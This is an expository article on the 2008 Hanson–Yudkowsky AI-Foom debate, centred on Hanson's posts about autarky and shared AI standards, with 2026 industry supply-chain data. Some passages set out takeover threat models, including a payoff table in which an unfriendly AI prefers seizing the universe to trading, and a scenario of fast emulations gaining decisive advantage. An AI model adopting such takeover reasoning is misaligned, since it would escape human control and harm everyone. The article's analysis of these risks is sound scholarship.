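# Robin Hanson's "Dreams of Autarky" and "Shared AI Wins" in the 2008 AI Foom debate

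## The 2008 debate over whether one AI project could outgrow the world

In the AI-Foom debate, a series of blog posts written mostly in November and December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether a single artificial intelligence could improve itself so quickly that it overtook the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this likely enough to plan around, but Hanson thought it very unlikely, mainly because innovators depend on many other innovators.

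Hanson taught economics at George Mason University and had earlier spent nine years as a computer researcher. Yudkowsky worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he had founded to work on AI with safe goals. They answered each other on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, which also ran guest posts by James Miller and Carl Shulman. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), published by MIRI, reprints the posts with Hanson's and Yudkowsky's comments under each one.

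Hanson and Yudkowsky first argued briefly in June 2008. The main debate began on 12 November, when Hanson posted "Fund UberTool?" Within four days he added two posts on the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart and a list titled "Friendliness Factors." On 18 November he set out where the two men agreed. "Dreams of Autarky" followed on 27 November, Yudkowsky's "Recursive Self-Improvement" on 1 December, "Shared AI Wins" on 6 December and Hanson's "Wrapping Up" on 7 December, though both kept posting until the middle of the month. (The book dates the post "AI Go Foom" 10 November, but Hanson quotes his own post of 18 November in it, so the date is probably a mistake.) In June 2011 they debated in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital, on the motion that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their new world than the first farmers or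 industrialists did of theirs. Yudkowsky's side led 45 to 40 before the debate and trailed 32 to 33 after it, with many more people undecided.

### Fast growth and local growth

"Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI becoming far more capable than everything else around it within hours or weeks. In his post of 1 December, he wrote that such an AI could quickly produce technology that would take humans decades. He gave molecular nanotechnology, manufacturing at the scale of single molecules, as a probable example. He called the event "a fast, local increase in capability" and said that most critics disputed "fast," while Hanson disputed "local."

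Growth is local when one project outgrows the rest of the world, and global when the whole economy speeds up together. Global growth could still be frighteningly fast, but many firms and countries would share the gains, and no single AI could dictate terms to the others.

Hanson expected economic growth to become much faster, but he did not expect one party to capture that growth. In *Outside View of Singularity*, Hanson (2008) counted perhaps four occasions on which a much faster mode of growth had appeared with little warning: animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Extrapolating from them, he expected another such transition, possibly within a century, after which the economy would double every week to every month. Yudkowsky put the economy's doubling time then at sixteen years, so Hanson was forecasting a speed-up of roughly 200 to 800 times.

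According to Hanson's summary of 18 November, he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that it would more likely than not arrive within a century. Both thought programmers might write it directly or copy a human brain into a computer (Hanson's "em," short for emulation), though Hanson expected ems first and Yudkowsky expected hand-written AI first. Both wanted some people to work on making it friendly. They disagreed about how likely a single hand-coded AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

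Speed mattered less to the argument than the phrase "hours or weeks" suggests. On 11 December Yudkowsky wrote that a foom lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world might have a year in which to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that they were still talking about a local foom, and that people had kept secrets for two years before. On 10 December Hanson had estimated that the scenario needed more than twenty orders of magnitude of growth in about a week, and Yudkowsky had rejected that figure. He pictured some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then an improvement of between a hundredfold and a millionfold before it reached nanotechnology, and further growth after that. A slower rise is easier to believe, but it gives rivals more time to notice and copy the leader, so the argument depends more on whatever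 keeps them from catching up.

### UberTool and Engelbart

Hanson began the main exchange with an imaginary company. Some tools help people improve other tools, and this can form a loop in which tool A improves B, B improves C, and C improves A. When the loop is short and the help is strong, all the tools can improve very quickly. These bursts of mutual improvement usually fade. Hanson counted at most three in human history that had noticeably changed the growth rate of the world economy.

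Hanson asked his readers to imagine themselves as venture capitalists considering a plan from a hypothetical company, UberTool Corp. The company believes it has found a set of tools that can rapidly improve one another, and it plans to spend millions on that process. It may sell a few minor patents along the way, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. It will work in private until its costs have fallen so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince his readers that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

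Yudkowsky answered that the invention would have to rank with animal brains, human brains, farming and industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool company whose people talked about return on investment, because people who believed in such a plan would not behave like an ordinary company.

The closest real case Hanson could find was Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan for using computers to augment human intellect, in which a team would build tools that helped it build better tools. He led such a team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco the mouse, hypertext, video conferencing and shared work over a network. The team seemed an excellent candidate for a takeoff because it was working with the most powerful invention of the century, its tools were unusually well suited to improving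 one another, and it saw both of these things long before others did. But it displaced nobody, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed.

Hanson wrote that most tools need "thousands of small insights" on top of the few large ones, and that the small ones usually build up in a large community of people who make and use the tools. A small team can have the big ideas early and still have to wait for everyone else to supply the rest. Hanson did not think Engelbart had missed some key idea, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to watch a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much. He then asked why, if UberTool is not a reasonable plan, it is reasonable to expect the same thing of a small team of AI minds, or of one.

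Engelbart's team is only one case, and the evidence from it is limited. Hanson himself noted that Engelbart never claimed his team might take over the world, and because the team lost its funding, we can't tell how far it would have gone with more. The years when it still had money are better evidence. The team had its own tools for years, and as far as Hanson could tell, they did not make it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Yudkowsky accepted that the team had failed but attributed the failure to the weak loop between Engelbart's tools and the human brains that designed them. He also asked how Engelbart's case differed from the two things he thought really had taken over the world, the first self-copying molecules and the first human minds.

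### What makes the winner win by more

Hanson replied by pointing to his earlier work on inequality in such transitions. In *Outside View of Singularity* he had argued that first movers gained a smaller advantage each time growth sped up, for three reasons. First, if a first mover's head start lasts for a fixed fraction of a doubling time, shorter doubling times leave it fewer generations in which to crowd others out. Second, as people get better at sharing information, a new idea can spread without its inventors replacing everyone else. Third, competitors who depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain began the industrial revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, to which it was closely tied, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders.

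"Friendliness Factors," posted on 16 November, turns this history into a checklist. Hanson imagines several firms racing to build the next generation of a product, such as a lawnmower or a cell phone, and asks how much better the best firm will be than the second best, the average or the worst. He lists fifteen factors and, on a sixteenth line, invites readers to suggest more. The table applies six of the factors to lawnmower makers.

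| Factor | In the lawnmower race | Winner's margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource variance | One firm has ten times the design budget of the others | Wider |
| Cumulative advantage | Last year's winner spends its profits on this year's design | Wider |
| Lumpy design | Quality turns on one decision, such as gasoline or battery power | Wider |
| Interdependence | The winner buys its blades from a rival, who earns something on every mower sold | Narrower |
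| Information leaks | Rivals take the best mower apart and copy what they find | Narrower |
| Shared standards | All the firms use the same engine mount, so a copied part fits | Narrower |

Lumpiness, the least obvious of these, is how far progress comes in a few large steps rather than many small ones. Suppose a mower can score up to 100 points, and all 100 depend on one choice that a firm is as likely to get wrong as right. Every firm then scores 0 or 100, and the standard deviation is 50 points. If the same 100 points are instead spread over a hundred independent one-point choices with the same odds, the standard deviation falls to 5, and about 95% of firms score between 40 and 60. The scores are closer because luck averages out, even though the firms are no more alike in talent. A team may leap ahead on a single idea if AI is like the first mower, but it would have to be right about almost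 everything at once if AI is like the second.

Hanson listed shared standards as a separate factor from leaks because standards let competitors understand and use what leaks out. A rival that learns how the best mower is built gains little if none of the parts fit its own machine. Some of the remaining factors have mixed effects. With more competitors, for instance, the best firm's lead over the second best shrinks, but its lead over the average grows.

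Hanson applied the list to history. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have wiped out every trace of any other, an extreme win for one competitor. The gains from farming and industry were shared far more evenly, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more freely, helped by shared standards. The pattern is suggestive but rests on a handful of events. Hanson acknowledged this limitation. He gave a probability of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before, and in 2013 he called the past transitions a "useful, if weak" guide.

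Yudkowsky objected to the post's title. He used "Friendly" for an AI with good values, whatever its market share, and said the post should have been called "Local vs. Global Takeoff." Hanson then reworded a sentence. Yudkowsky agreed with every factor the post listed and added his own.

### Yudkowsky's additions

Some of these factors concern the competitors' motives. Firms will share more information if they share values or expect a smooth range of payoffs rather than one grand prize. For this reason, Hanson thought AI projects whose values differed were less likely to cooperate than Engelbart was to let other scientists use the mouse. Other factors concern control of resources. Many people can use a good design at once, but an AI that seized the poorly defended computers on the Internet could defend them against other AIs. Hanson also proposed a factor he called "structure variance." The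 more differently the competitors are built, the more their results will vary and the fewer standards they may share.

Yudkowsky's most important addition, in his view, was "recursivity," the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work or changes its own structure. A better AI might design its own successor, whereas a better lawnmower doesn't help people design next year's model. He wrote that recursivity and structure variance, along with the curve of self-improvement implied in cumulative advantage, explained why human brains took over and Engelbart didn't.

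Yudkowsky later used a bond that pays $10 a year as an illustration. An owner who spends the interest has received $30 after three years, and the total grows linearly, y = m·t. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, the growth rate depends on the amount already there, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially. Yudkowsky argued that natural selection had built human brains, and human brains had built science and technology, but the technology had not yet redesigned the brains. An AI that rewrites its own methods of thinking would add that missing feedback. He did not believe anyone could solve such equations for a real AI, and he did not claim that the feedback always leads to continued improvement. The program EURISKO could modify its own rules of thumb, but it improved for a while and then ran out of useful changes. He expected a self-improving system either to stall in this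 way or to improve explosively, with only a very narrow range between.

Hanson commented that he was "not sure" he understood recursivity, and that he did not see why AIs should have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He answered more fully in "Wrapping Up," arguing that dozens of factors speed one another up in a real economy, and the result is usually still exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. A model can produce infinite growth if it includes only two factors that reinforce each other and omits the rest, along with diminishing returns. In his view, a real foom would need a feedback loop much stronger than everything that dampens it.

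Even a loop that strong would settle only half of the dispute, because recursion explains only why growth might be fast. Growth would be local only if the project could keep improving without much outside help and its improvements did not spread to everyone else, that is, only if the project resembled UberTool. In the exchange as Hanson and Yudkowsky published it, Hanson disputed both conditions, and each of the two posts develops one item on his list.

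"Dreams of Autarky" is about interdependence. Autarky is self-sufficiency, where a group makes what it needs instead of trading for it. Most of the post is excerpted from a 1999 essay by Hanson about futurists who expect far too much autarky. They imagine space colonies, desktop factories and lone superhuman AIs that get by without the rest of the world. Hanson wrote in the essay that one small group could take over only if progress in its field depended entirely on advances the group could make by itself, and if progress in that field were enough to overtake everyone.

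"Shared AI Wins" develops the argument about shared standards. New technologies usually start out in many designs and then settle on a few. Developers who use the common design can then build on one another's work, and anyone who starts again from scratch falls behind. Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because of structure variance, since AIs built on different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. The two also disagreed again about lumpy design, this time over how much of intelligence lies in a few deep features of a system and how much in its store of knowledge and skills. In "Wrapping Up," posted the next day, Hanson pictured a large community of AI developers who kept to common standards and shared most of what their systems knew. He wrote that the whole AI sector might then grow very quickly, but that it was hard to imagine one project "zooming vastly ahead of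 others."

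## "Dreams of Autarky": dependence on outside suppliers

Hanson first sketched his argument about self-sufficiency in a 1999 message to a mailing list, *Dreams of Autarky*, which he expanded into an essay of the same title in 2001. He added only two closing sentences to the selections in his 2008 post, writing that the selections' relevance to his discussion with Yudkowsky "should be obvious."

"Dreams of Autarky" describes a bias Hanson suspected in people who, like him, expected very large changes. He proposed that these futurists, perhaps without noticing, still pictured the future as a set of units about as independent as a tribe. Human cells make most of what they need, and a human body needs little more than air, water, food and some warmth. Until a few centuries ago, most people lived in small groups that were also fairly self-sufficient. Today a product sold in one town may contain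 parts from distant factories, which get their materials from elsewhere. Places that specialize get so much better at their specialty that the gains far outweigh the cost of transport. Hanson thought human minds had not caught up with this change.

He gave six examples:

- space colonies that import almost nothing from Earth
- "genie" nanotechnology, small factories that can make any product, including more factories
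- AI that can pass a Turing test
- a "local singularity," in which one small group outgrows the world
- crypto credentials, which would let people keep their digital identities separate
- private law, under which any two people could choose the laws that govern their dealings

Hanson used "Turing test" to mean fooling someone at a distance into thinking a machine is human. He argued that small pieces of software are cheap to use and copy but expensive to adapt, because each depends heavily on its context. Human knowledge is expensive to use, but it adapts well because people have broad common sense. Businesses therefore leave heavy computation to machines and general knowledge to people. A machine that passed the test would combine the two advantages in one large module that depended much less on its context. Hanson thought copying human minds might achieve this but found the prospects for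 other methods "not encouraging."

The local singularity is the example closest to Foom. Hanson accepted that growth might speed up again, but he pointed out that the parts of the modern economy grow together. For instance, designing smaller chips keeps getting harder, and the industry can keep shrinking them only because a richer world spends more on the problem. Regions that were isolated from each other grew more slowly. Hanson wrote that the world had not yet seen a powerful technology that one small group could advance alone.

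A bias can explain why people hold a belief without showing that the belief is false. Yudkowsky had raised this objection a day earlier to another of Hanson's posts, and Hanson had acknowledged the point in that post. In "Dreams of Autarky", Hanson also allows that self-sufficiency is physically possible, and asks whether anyone would find it worth the cost. His case against Foom therefore depends more on the economics of trade than on tribal psychology, and Yudkowsky had already accepted much of the economics.

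### A small share of a large process

In "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive," posted on 26 November, Yudkowsky explained why a company like UberTool would normally fail, using a number, k, borrowed from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that split another. In a self-improving system, it is the average number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. The chain dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. The first self-sustaining nuclear reaction, in Chicago in 1942, had a k of only 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes.

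Yudkowsky's example of a low k was an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster. Suppose running it on its own code makes it 20% faster. It can then do a little more searching for improvements in the same time, which raises the total gain to 24%, then 24.8%, approaching a limit of 25%. Each gain produces another gain a fifth as large, so k is 0.2.

Buying progress from outside lowers k because a company can apply its private methods only to its own work, not to its supplier's chip factory. Yudkowsky calculated that if a group creates 1% of the progress it uses, a 50% improvement in its own work becomes a 0.5% improvement overall. The table extends his example to larger shares. The last two columns assume an illustrative k of 1.2 for a group that does everything itself.

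| Share of progress made in-house | Overall gain from a 50% internal gain | k | Total improvements started by one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.012 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.12 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 25% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 45% | 1.08 | No limit |

The overall gain rises steadily with the share of the work the group does itself, but on these figures the total doesn't change dramatically until that share reaches about 83%. At that point k reaches 1 and the improvements can sustain themselves. This is one way Hanson could be right about every company so far and Yudkowsky could still be right about a future AI.

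The calculation also overstates the group's advantage, because it adds inside and outside progress together. If the group has to wait for outside parts before taking its next step, the 10% of the work done outside limits its speed. Even if the group did its own 90% instantly, it would move only ten times as fast as before.

Yudkowsky concluded that a firm whose progress depends on "thousands and millions of engineers" elsewhere will not get far ahead of them, unless it has a tool that is itself a mind and can take over more and more of their work. He and Hanson therefore agreed that dependence on suppliers holds a project back, but disagreed about whether AI could remove that dependence.

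### Absorbing the supply chain

Yudkowsky posted "Total Nano Domination" on the same day as "Dreams of Autarky." He began with computing, where no company or country had turned an early advantage into control of the world. Engelbart could write better software, but he had to buy chips from Intel and electricity from a utility. Molecular nanotechnology might be different, because a factory that can build things from atoms can also build its own solar cells and spare parts.

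He did not think this settled the matter. A machine might make 25%, 90% or 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside. Several countries could pass through these stages at nearly the same time, and the first to finish would still have to design and debug its weapons. For these reasons Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology might arrive gradually, without giving anyone a sudden advantage. Hanson's essay gives another reason to doubt a sudden advantage, which is that manufacturing equipment made up only about 5% of the economy, by his figures, and control of atoms would make only that part cheap. A genie factory would also have to automate quality control, waste management and repairs, which would take far better AI than anyone had.

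Yudkowsky then supposed that nanotechnology was already widespread and that several countries were racing to produce ems. One team gets research-capable ems a day before the others. Because nanocomputers are fast, its ems think at 10,000 times human speed. In the first hour they do more than a year of work, which they use to reach 100,000 times human speed. The next hour gives them about eleven years, which they use to reach a million times. At that speed, the other 22 hours of the day give them about 2,500 years. Even without upgrades, a one-day lead would give them 27 years.

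He concluded that races become less stable as a technology takes over more of its own supply chain. When a laboratory reports a 50% better battery today, little changes, because somebody has to build a factory first. If every army could adopt the battery in five minutes, the same report could start a military crisis.

The example depends heavily on how fast the computers are. Yudkowsky noted that if ems arrived while computers were still slow, the first might run at a hundredth of human speed, and the team would gain no special advantage. (A one-day lead would then be worth about 14 minutes of thought.) He also said he didn't really believe in the fast-computer scenario, because he expected someone to build an unfriendly AI on such powerful computers first. Hanson asked whether the leading team was supposed to outproduce everyone else within the day. Yudkowsky answered that it hardly needed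 to produce anything, since roughly a cubic meter of nanocomputers and a megawatt of electricity would run enough ems. This matters for Hanson's argument because a group that already owns the hardware it needs can do without its suppliers for a day.

In the comments on "Dreams of Autarky," Hanson distinguished automatic production from local production, which the idea of a genie factory combines. He and Yudkowsky both expected automation to increase gradually, but Hanson argued that production could be automatic without being local. Each group might automate one stage and ship its output to the next. Yudkowsky replied that computing had not developed that way. Sending data costs almost nothing, yet an ordinary computer does its own hard calculations instead of sending them to distant specialized processors. He added that this proved nothing, and Hanson doubted that anyone knew whether future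 conditions would favor local production.

### When the leader stops trading

Suppliers restrain a leader only while the leader wants to keep trading. In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman (2008) argued that if investors could control brain emulations (ems) well enough to keep their wealth, someone could also use a controlled population of ems to set up a single world authority. Hanson replied to both him and Yudkowsky in "Total Tech Wars" on 29 November.

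Hanson wrote that people can treat any conflict as a total war, in which they refuse to cooperate with the other side and devote everything to winning. Such a war exists as soon as one large group believes in it, because the others then have to respond. He asked both men not to start one by talking loosely about it. He preferred that em companies seek profits for their shareholders and let themselves depend on one another, expecting others to do the same.

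The post also contains Hanson's largest concession. He agreed that a group "could gain enormous wealth" if it suddenly made the last breakthrough in modeling the brain when computers were already cheap enough to run an em for far less than a human wage. If the group saw itself in a total war, it might also try to turn the breakthrough into overwhelming military power. Ems would displace human workers gradually if the modeling were ready well before computers became cheap. Yudkowsky had made nearly the same distinction two days earlier, and both thought the danger was greatest if hardware was already cheap when the last piece of software was completed.

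Yudkowsky replied in the comments with a payoff table for an unfriendly AI that has just gained a decisive lead. The AI gets 10 "utilons," or units of whatever it values, from sharing its technology and trading, and 1,000 from taking over the universe, so he expected it to take over. If failure were worth nothing, the AI would prefer to attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 1%. The table explains why trade would not restrain an AI that no longer needed its partners. But it assumes the decisive lead that Hanson doubted anyone would get, and doesn't explain how the AI stopped needing its partners.

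For that, Yudkowsky described three ways in which a field of technology might be laid out:

- **Smooth:** No participant can take over, even if nobody shares anything.
- **Steep:** A participant who stops sharing can pull ahead through compound growth, but sharing keeps everyone close together.
- **Cliffs:** Even after everyone has shared their results, one further discovery may give its owner the option of taking over. A participant might also leave the agreement, keep reading what the others publish and add private advances of its own.

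Expectations can be self-fulfilling only in the steep case, where the outcome depends on each side's decision to share. Yudkowsky thought nanotechnology was probably a steep case and AI a cliff. Hanson answered that anything can look winner-take-all if people expect others to treat it that way, so Yudkowsky needed a separate argument that AI was special. Hanson had not yet seen one that worked.

### What AI developers buy in 2026

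Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had to describe its suppliers when it prepared to sell shares to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that its filing of 2 November listed about $895.4 billion in future spending commitments, most of it for computing and infrastructure. An amendment eight days later raised the total to $900.9 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), $70.7 billion of this is due within twelve months, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17 billion. Anthropic may not have to spend all of the money, since $213.8 billion of the original total is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026).

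Most of Anthropic's important suppliers are also its rivals. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reported that Anthropic rents computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, rivals that also invest in it and buy its products. It has also agreed to take up to $120.5 billion of capacity from SpaceX through 2029. Anthropic warned investors that the three cloud providers might put their own computing needs first, and might learn things about its business that help them compete with it. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, counted eighteen ties between Anthropic and the companies that supply it, invest in it or house its computers.

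These suppliers have suppliers too. SpaceX uses Nvidia chips to provide its capacity. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had reached $115.8 billion, about 93% of it from data centers. Nvidia designs its chips, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. At each step a few specialists serve many customers, much as Hanson's essay would lead one to expect. Yudkowsky's observation about ordinary computers also fits today's AI industry poorly, since Anthropic wrote software that sends each job to whichever of four kinds of chip suits it, in data centers that belong to other companies.

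Some developers are trying to become more independent. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips, and Google also trains its own leading models, which probably brings it closer to self-sufficiency than Anthropic. But Google relies on outside factories to make its chips, which it also rents to Anthropic. Anthropic's own plan, Anthropic Direct, is meant to reduce its dependence on competitors. Partners find the land and power and run the data centers, and Anthropic leases the computing for $125.2 billion over five years. Forlini listed Broadcom, Google and Amazon as the largest sources of potential financing for Anthropic's infrastructure, so two competitors, Google and Amazon, remain involved.

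Governments can break these ties. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. In the essay, Hanson cites people's willingness to restrict trade as a sign that they underrate it, and in "Total Tech Wars" he warned that governments exaggerate both the advantage of being first and the harm of letting others lead. The controls use China's dependence to hold it back, as he would predict. They also give China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, so the dependence may not last.

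How strongly this evidence counts against a local Foom depends on what the money buys. The contracts show that a leading developer can't expand quickly without many other companies, but they don't measure how much of its progress it makes itself, which is the quantity in Yudkowsky's calculation. A developer might spend half its revenue on other companies' computers and still invent most of the methods it runs on them. If AI systems took over that research and found large improvements in software alone, they could use the chips the developer already had. The data centers' owners could still switch the machines off if they noticed in time and wanted to.

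### The Turing-test forecast

Hanson's essay ends with a forecast that people can now check. He wrote that software might slowly become "collectively much smarter than people" long before anyone bothered to make a single module that could pass a Turing test. (The 1999 message says that software might become much smarter than people, without the word "collectively.") He reasoned that if it remained cheaper to combine specialized programs with human common sense, nobody would have much reason to put common sense into one program.

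A single module has since passed the Turing test. Jones and Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025) used university students and paid online participants as judges. Each judge exchanged text messages with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the real person. They chose Meta's Llama 3.1 56% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from chance. They chose the 1960s chatbot ELIZA 23% of the time and the older GPT-4o 21% of the time.

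The two successful models had instructions to play a young, internet-savvy person, and both fell below 40% without them. The five-minute conversations were also short. But the essay's standard was only that a machine could fool someone at a distance, and GPT-4.5 met it.

The other half of the forecast is harder to judge because there is no agreed way to measure how smart the world's software is collectively. By 2025 specialized programs had beaten people at many narrow tasks for decades, yet people still did most work that needed general knowledge. It is hard to argue that software as a whole had by then long been much smarter than people, so the order Hanson predicted looks wrong. Companies did bother to build single models with broad common sense, and found they could sell the same model for many different jobs.

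That is a failure of the essay's view of AI and, to a lesser extent, of its view of trade. Hanson used "autarky" both for software that needs little help from its context and for a group that needs little help from the rest of the economy. GPT-4.5 was independent in the first sense, which he had doubted, since one model could talk about almost anything. Producing it still required chips from outside suppliers and an enormous amount of text written by other people.

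## "Shared AI Wins": common standards and traded knowledge

A project that could do without suppliers would still lose its advantage if rivals could copy what its AI had learned. Yudkowsky argued in "Permitted Possibilities and Locality", posted on 3 December 2008, that rivals mostly could not do this, and Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins".

### Why Yudkowsky expected gains to stay local

Yudkowsky began by describing the future he thought Hanson expected, warning that he might have it wrong. In that future, many specialized AIs each match or beat people in one field, though no single AI can do everything a person can. The AIs trade knowledge and skills, and the whole economy of AIs, owners and suppliers improves together.

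He doubted that such specialists would exist. A skill like biological research draws on many parts of the brain working together, and he compared an AI with only that skill to an economy that can make toasters but not dishwashers or light bulbs. An AI good enough to replace a biologist could probably learn many other jobs too.

Yudkowsky also doubted that AIs would trade much. In 2008 a programmer could get a database of chess games, but nobody sold ready-made "cognitive content," meaning the concepts and habits a program forms as it learns. He attributed this to the variety of AI designs, but thought even two copies of the same program would have trouble sharing what they learned. If each copy saw an apple for the first time, formed its own concept of it and built further ideas on that concept, their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language." They could begin a common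 vocabulary by looking at the same apple together, but would still need a special language to share the rest.

Improvements to code would be hard to trade for the same reason. An AI can change its own source code much more easily than it can sell the change to an AI with different code. General algorithms would be easier to sell, but the buyer would have to understand what they were for and how to add them to its own code. An AI that could do this could already do AI research, so Yudkowsky thought a takeoff might well start before such a market existed.

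Yudkowsky allowed some exceptions. Programmers might design a family of near-identical AIs to trade with one another, and superintelligences might find translation easy. But he argued that trade among AIs wouldn't protect people, because nobody could install the improvements in a human brain. Humans would be like a country that can't adopt any new technology. Even if Hanson was right that growth would be global, people could still be left behind.

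### Hanson's reply

Hanson based his reply on the tendency of new technologies to settle on a few common designs. Early inventors tried steam-powered cars and sent mail through pneumatic tubes. Designs vary most before anyone builds them. People learn which designs work by building them, and the popular ones gain a further advantage because so many people already use them. Competitors then make only small changes to the accepted design.

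Yudkowsky had based his case partly on the designs he saw at conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Hanson replied that visionaries naturally take incompatible approaches, while commercial developers try much harder to match standards and share sources.

He then argued that a cell, an ecosystem or a developed economy needs a great deal of good content as well as a good structure, and that people who start from scratch rarely beat established groups that can share improvements. He called it "pure fantasy" that someone could create human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. In a 2010 post, "Is the City-ularity Near?", he compared minds to cities. Land around New York is worth trillions of dollars because of how people have organized the city. But cities work mostly because people got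 many details right, and nobody has a deep theory of cities that would let a designer suddenly build a far better one.

In the comments, Yudkowsky asked Hanson whether a human baby gets raw data, data preprocessed by its parents, or standardized data. Hanson answered that a baby gets raw data and has a good architecture, but its genes also supply a lot of information about which patterns to expect. He added that parents then direct its attention to useful patterns and tell it many things. Yudkowsky said this was much like the AI he had in mind, except that the AI would start with less built-in information, mostly rules for learning from evidence.

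Hanson used "content" to mean anything within the architecture that helps a mind focus its attention well, not only facts such as the capital of France. He thought good learning rules would not get an AI very far unless it could also "inherit big chunks of the vast human content heritage." This claim is weaker than "pure fantasy" suggests, since it leaves open how the AI would inherit that content.

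### Cyc

Hanson's favored candidate was Cyc, a database of common-sense knowledge that Douglas Lenat's team had been writing by hand since the 1980s. They entered each piece as a logical statement so that a program could draw conclusions from it. This is difficult because everyday statements have exceptions. Lenat (1995) noted that some everyday statements are plainly false during heart surgery, so the system needs information about the context in which each one holds. He thought Cyc was nearly ready to support language understanding and machine learning, and had very high hopes for both over the next ten years.

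Lenat had earlier built EURISKO, the self-modifying program that Yudkowsky admired. According to Hanson (2008) in *I Heart Cyc*, Lenat concluded from EURISKO that architecture is overrated and that AIs learn slowly because they know so little. Lenat therefore thought people should enter knowledge by hand until a system knows enough to read and learn for itself. Hanson found this reasonable. He expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they had to translate it into another form. He also noted that if Lenat was right, a Foom based on architecture would be less plausible.

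Yudkowsky thought Cyc was hopeless. He proposed replacing every English name in an AI with a random string of characters and seeing what it could still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still count and check some simple logic, but he thought the rest of its knowledge was fake, because nothing connected its word for Paris to the city. It also lacked probabilistic reasoning and any way to sense or act. Hanson replied that random strings would also ruin a person's ability to hold a conversation, so the test was poor. He added that answering encyclopedia questions may or may not be the best weak ability to develop first.

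Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. The project still has customers, but language models became far more capable by learning from ordinary text, without its database. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would be feasible "well before" AIs able to use random human writings. Zack M. Davis called that prediction clearly falsified in a comment on Jotto999's LessWrong post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). By 2011 Hanson had acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or the wrong content or format. Cyc's failure is strong evidence against writing knowledge by hand, but not against the idea that an AI needs a lot of knowledge.

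### Convergence on the transformer

Hanson's prediction about common standards held up much better. In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, a neural network in which each part of a text can draw information directly from the other parts. They designed it for translation, but developers soon used it for general language models and then for images, speech and proteins. Most leading language models are still transformers or close relatives. The designs presented at the conferences Yudkowsky attended had varied far more.

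Convergence also made it easier to share improvements in code. When someone publishes a better way to train transformers, other developers can often use it in their existing systems. People do most of this sharing, whereas Yudkowsky was writing about AIs that trade among themselves. The difference matters little for the question of local growth, because rivals can catch up either way.

But the industry converged on general models, as Yudkowsky's toaster analogy implied, rather than on a market of specialized parts. In a comment on Jotto999's post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky looked unusually good on general-purpose engineering, while Hanson looked only typical.

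### Passing learned content between models

Common designs don't guarantee that one model can use what another has learned. The methods below transfer different things, and some work only between models that share a starting point.

| Method | What passes to the other model | Common starting model needed? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building on a released model | Everything the first model learned | Yes, the released model itself |
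| Averaging weights | Results of separate further training | In practice, yes |
| Distillation | Knowledge and skills that show in the outputs | No |
| Translating embeddings | The representation of a particular text | No |
| Subliminal learning | A preference or other trait | Disputed |

The simplest method is to start from someone else's model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it, and train it further for a new job. The developer gets everything the model has learned without needing to understand any of it. An open-weight model is close to the off-the-shelf product that Yudkowsky could not find in 2008, although the owners of the strongest models keep their weights private.

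Two teams that start from the same model can sometimes combine their work by averaging their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers have done this successfully with image and language models. It usually fails for models that started from different weights, for a reason similar to the one in Yudkowsky's apple example. Suppose one network detects edges with its first unit and colors with its second, and another network does the reverse. Both networks work, but averaging their weights produces two units that each detect a mix of edges and colors.

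Distillation avoids this problem by training one model, the student, on another's outputs. The two models can have different designs because the student learns from text, as it would from a human author's writing. In January 2025, for instance, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained six smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with its larger model R1. The smaller models came from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and they became much better at mathematics. However, a student can learn only what the outputs reveal, and a developer can limit who gets them.

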